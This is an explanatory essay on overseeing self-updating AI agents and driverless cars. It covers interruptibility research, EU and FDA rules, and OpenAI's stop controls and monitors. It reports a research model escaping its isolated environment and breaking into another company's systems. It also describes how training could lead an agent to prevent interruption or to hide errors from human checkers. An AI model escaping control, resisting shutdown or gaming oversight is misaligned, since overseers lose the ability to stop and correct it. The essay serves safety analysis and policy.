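A model's version number identifies only part of the agent. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the programs it can use and any notes it saves between tasks. If it saves a note that one supplier's invoices are always correct, it may check the next one less carefully, although the model's weights have not changed. A useful record would include all of this, but California's takeover reports lack even the software version.

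The fifth assumption fails most clearly. People notice a crash within seconds, but a wrong payment may come to light only when an auditor checks the accounts, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may never be found. If discovery takes 90 days on average, the developer will have released two more versions by then, and a staged release lasting a few days will reveal little. Staff therefore have to look for errors. If they check 300 randomly chosen payments and find nothing wrong, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 1% are wrong. If the system makes 300 payments a day, three of them could still be wrong.

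### How interruptions can change what a system learns

Each time staff stop the agent, they create a record that the developer may use for training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how such interruptions affect reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible.

In one example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk outside, trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, which nobody intended. In a worse case, a system could learn to prevent people from interrupting it.

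Orseau and Armstrong begin by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. While the interruption lasts, the system follows a separate policy, such as standing still. They call a system safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Interruptions may bias its choices at first, but the bias has to disappear over time.

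Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q-value available in the next situation)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (Q-value of the action actually taken next)

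Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the office agent can either file an invoice, which earns 0.6, or prepare a payment, which earns nothing until the agent sends it and receives 1. With γ at 0.9, preparing a payment is worth 0.9, so the agent prepares payments. Now suppose the accountant stops half of them, and those earn nothing. Under Sarsa, the value of preparing a payment falls to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the agent switches to filing. Under Q-learning, the value stays at 0.9 because the target uses the best available action, even when the accountant forces a different one.

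Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of one way of acting while the system follows another. Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of what the system actually does, including any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which the update after an interruption uses an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the forced one.

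They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner too powerful for any real computer to run. They presented it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, described the paper in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it.

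### Why the proof does not cover today's models

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that there are a finite number of situations, that the system can reach each one from any other, and that it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. An office agent cannot meet these conditions because it rarely sees exactly the same situation twice and cannot undo some mistakes, such as a large payment to a fraudster.

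The system has to keep exploring, but if a person always stops it in a certain situation, it never finds out what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore lets the stop button fail at random during learning, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule they give, with its constant set to one, a press would still fail one time in ten after the system has met a situation 100 times. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but slows the learning. Developers could accept such a button in a simulator, but it would be hard to accept in a car or in an agent with access to a bank account.

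The most important gap concerns the training method. Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which directly make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, without using a table of values. These methods are a form of policy search, and Orseau and Armstrong wrote that it was unclear whether policy-search algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible. Policy-gradient methods usually learn from the model's own recent attempts, and in that way they resemble Sarsa more than Q-learning. This resemblance is a reason to test for the bias, but it does not show that any particular model has it.

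If the developer scores a stopped task as a failure, training makes the steps that led to the stop less likely. This is the right result if the payment was wrong. But if the accountant stopped a correct payment out of caution, the agent may learn to avoid useful work, or to avoid the kind of work that people check.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix the problem by deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if the accountant mostly stops unusual payments, the remaining records will contain mostly routine ones.

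Their analysis also assumes that the designers chose the right reward, and it considers only what a system learns from being interrupted itself. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about people monitoring and switching off machines, which may also affect how it responds to a stop order.

### What the car tests would miss

No car standard appears to require a test for interruption bias. UN Regulation 157 and California's rules cover whether a driver or remote staff can take control, but this bias would change how the car drives before anyone tries to. The dataset analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, because it could reveal that the training clips overrepresent the errors that drivers notice.

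Cars have some protection from the problem because their weights stay fixed between releases and makers can make the brake pedal work independently of the network. But fleet learning still uses interventions as training data. If a maker trains version 13 of the motorway car's software to reduce takeovers, the number may fall because the car drives better, or because it waits longer before issuing a request to intervene or drives so smoothly that the driver doesn't notice a problem.

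Engineers could check this by training two copies of the model on the same recordings, the first with the drivers' interventions as labels and the second with labels from reviewers who judged the correct response without knowing whether the driver had stepped in. If the first copy requests a takeover later than the second in the same test scenarios, training on the interventions has delayed its requests. The office agent's developer could run the same comparison by counting how often each copy asks the accountant a question.

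### The EU AI Act's rules on continued learning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with continued learning more directly than the car rules do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement addresses the complacency that investigators found in the Tempe test driver. The stop requirement, however, depends on there being a safe state in which to halt.

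Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, where biased outputs influence later inputs. The office agent would create such a loop if it filed a repair bill under the wrong heading and later trained on those accounts. It is doubtful whether the article covers interruption bias, because an accountant's stop order is not an output of the system.

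Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the oversight and feedback-loop rules. It replaces a paragraph of Article 43 on assessing regulated products but keeps the exception for planned changes. But the high-risk duties will apply later than planned. According to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

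The office agent would probably not be high-risk. The listed uses fall into eight areas, which include recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not paying invoices. It would come under the rules if the company also had it rank job applicants.

Under Article 2, most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which are among the products listed in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include human oversight and feedback loops, but not the exception for planned changes, which is in Article 43, a different part of the Act. A carmaker therefore can't use that exception to get a retrained model through type approval.

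The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance does not have a safety function. Such AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a feature that learns the driver's preferred following distance would probably count even if the maker sold it as a comfort function.

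The EU now regulates more products the way it regulates cars. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the EU moved machinery into Section B to keep the machinery rules from overlapping with the AI Act.

### Plans for change that a regulator reviews in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned changes further for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

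The plan is part of the maker's application to sell the device. It describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change may need one.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, as long as the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The plan could not allow retraining it to detect tumours, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

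Under UN Regulation 156, the carmaker itself judges whether a new model affects an approval. With a change control plan, the regulator reviews the criteria for judging updates before the maker has one to defend. A plan for the motorway car could require that a new version miss no more obstacles than the last, perform no worse in any known scenario, and give drivers at least as much warning as before. Version 13 would fail the third requirement if it warned drivers of a failing camera later than version 12 did.

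FDA plans can also cover changes that happen automatically or differ from one hospital to another. They could therefore be a way to handle learning inside individual products, an issue the car rules mostly leave open. The maker would still have to state in advance how it will check each copy of the product.

The approach suits a general agent less well, because developers often retrain such an agent to do things that nobody has listed. A plan could still cover one task, such as matching invoices to orders. It could also include the test with planted wrong payments, and bar a new version from use if the accountant caught fewer of them than before. Neither the AI Act's exception nor the FDA's three-part plan specifically requires a test of whether people can still oversee the system after it has learned.

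The AI Act does not guarantee outside review of the plan. For most of the listed high-risk uses, developers assess their own systems, so a developer could write a vague plan and then approve it.

### What OpenAI has adopted

AI companies have begun to use some of the methods that carmakers use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. Some of them have counterparts in the car rules:

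| Question | OpenAI | Nearest car counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before wider use? | A safety review of the model and its safeguards at each stage | California's separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment |
| How fast is a stop? | Model output ends within 35 seconds of the order | A Level 3 car begins to stop at least ten seconds after an unanswered request, or sooner after a severe failure |
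| What if the stopping system fails? | Model output ends | A car without a fallback user has to reach a safe stop by itself |
| Who needs a safety case? | A goal for frontier training runs | A requirement for approval under UN Regulation 185 |

Under OpenAI's reviews, unlike California's rules, no public authority has to issue a permit. An internal advisory group at OpenAI may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Outsiders test the most capable models before release.

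The protections also change from stage to stage. During training, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Before staff begin to use the new model, OpenAI replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves, much as a carmaker reruns recorded scenarios. Once staff begin to use the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The office agent would start at this stage, with real files and real accounts.

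OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt. The system tracks research jobs, and when it receives an order to stop one, the computers that run the model reject the job's next request. The halt therefore works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into the program. Temporarily stored permissions can delay the halt by up to 35 seconds, and the company is trying to eliminate this delay.

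The halt would not directly protect the office agent's customer. It covers research, while OpenAI has separate shutdown procedures for the services it sells, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Stopping a model's output also does not undo its earlier actions. An agent that sent a payment every five seconds could send seven more in 35 seconds, and the company would then have to recover the money.

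The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders a stop. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the training job ran for another two and a half hours. A fast stop control would have shortened only part of the response, as in a driver's takeover.

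OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job without waiting for a person. This helps only with problems the monitors can detect, and a car's request to intervene has the same limit. False alarms could also tempt engineers to make the monitors less sensitive. Before the Tempe crash, Uber delayed emergency braking in its test cars for a similar reason.

Safety cases remain less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. UL 4600 deals mainly with a finished car, whose driving model could not hurt anyone while it was training on a server. OpenAI has reason to start during training, because in July one of its unreleased research models escaped its isolated environment during a security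 test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

In one respect, OpenAI's rules for model changes are more explicit than California's, which require no amended permit for a retrained model. OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But the requirement to revise a report depends on capabilities and risk, so it might not apply to an update that leaves the office agent equally capable but moves its errors to payments that the accountant has learned to trust.

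### Whether cars are a good model for general AI

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, thinks people who work on other kinds of AI should learn from cars. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she compared how language models guess the next word with how a car's software guesses what is on the road. Both can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and neither amounts to judgement under uncertainty. She also argued that maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it, because a model becomes outdated as the world changes.

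Koopman and Widen point out that a human driver not only steers but also notices when conditions have become unsuitable, obeys the law and deals with situations that nobody planned for. Without a driver, the designers have to assign each of these duties to something else. Koopman and Widen suggest that their revised safety definitions could also help with other autonomous systems. The same issue arises with the office agent, because the clerk it replaces might have phoned a supplier about a suspicious account number without being told to.

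*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) supports borrowing from older industries in general. It adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power to the special problems of AI, and recommends doing much of the risk management before the final training run.

The opposing case is that cars are too narrow a model. A retrained car still has the same task, so engineers can rerun old scenarios and count crashes per mile. A retrained agent may gain abilities that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI similarly doubts that its safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The number of agents can also change. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and a safety record for single agents is little evidence of how safe such a group is.

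Experience with long tasks supports this objection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work for long periods failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused staff access and used the failures to develop new tests. ISO 21448 prescribes much the same response when a carmaker discovers an unknown hazard, so the procedure also applies to general AI. The statistics apply less well, because an agent's next task may have little in common with the ones it has completed safely.

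The lessons about people depend less on the kind of machine. An accountant who approves payments all day has the same limited attention as a driver who supervises a car, and an AI developer has the same incentive as a carmaker to assume that the human supervisor will catch the errors.
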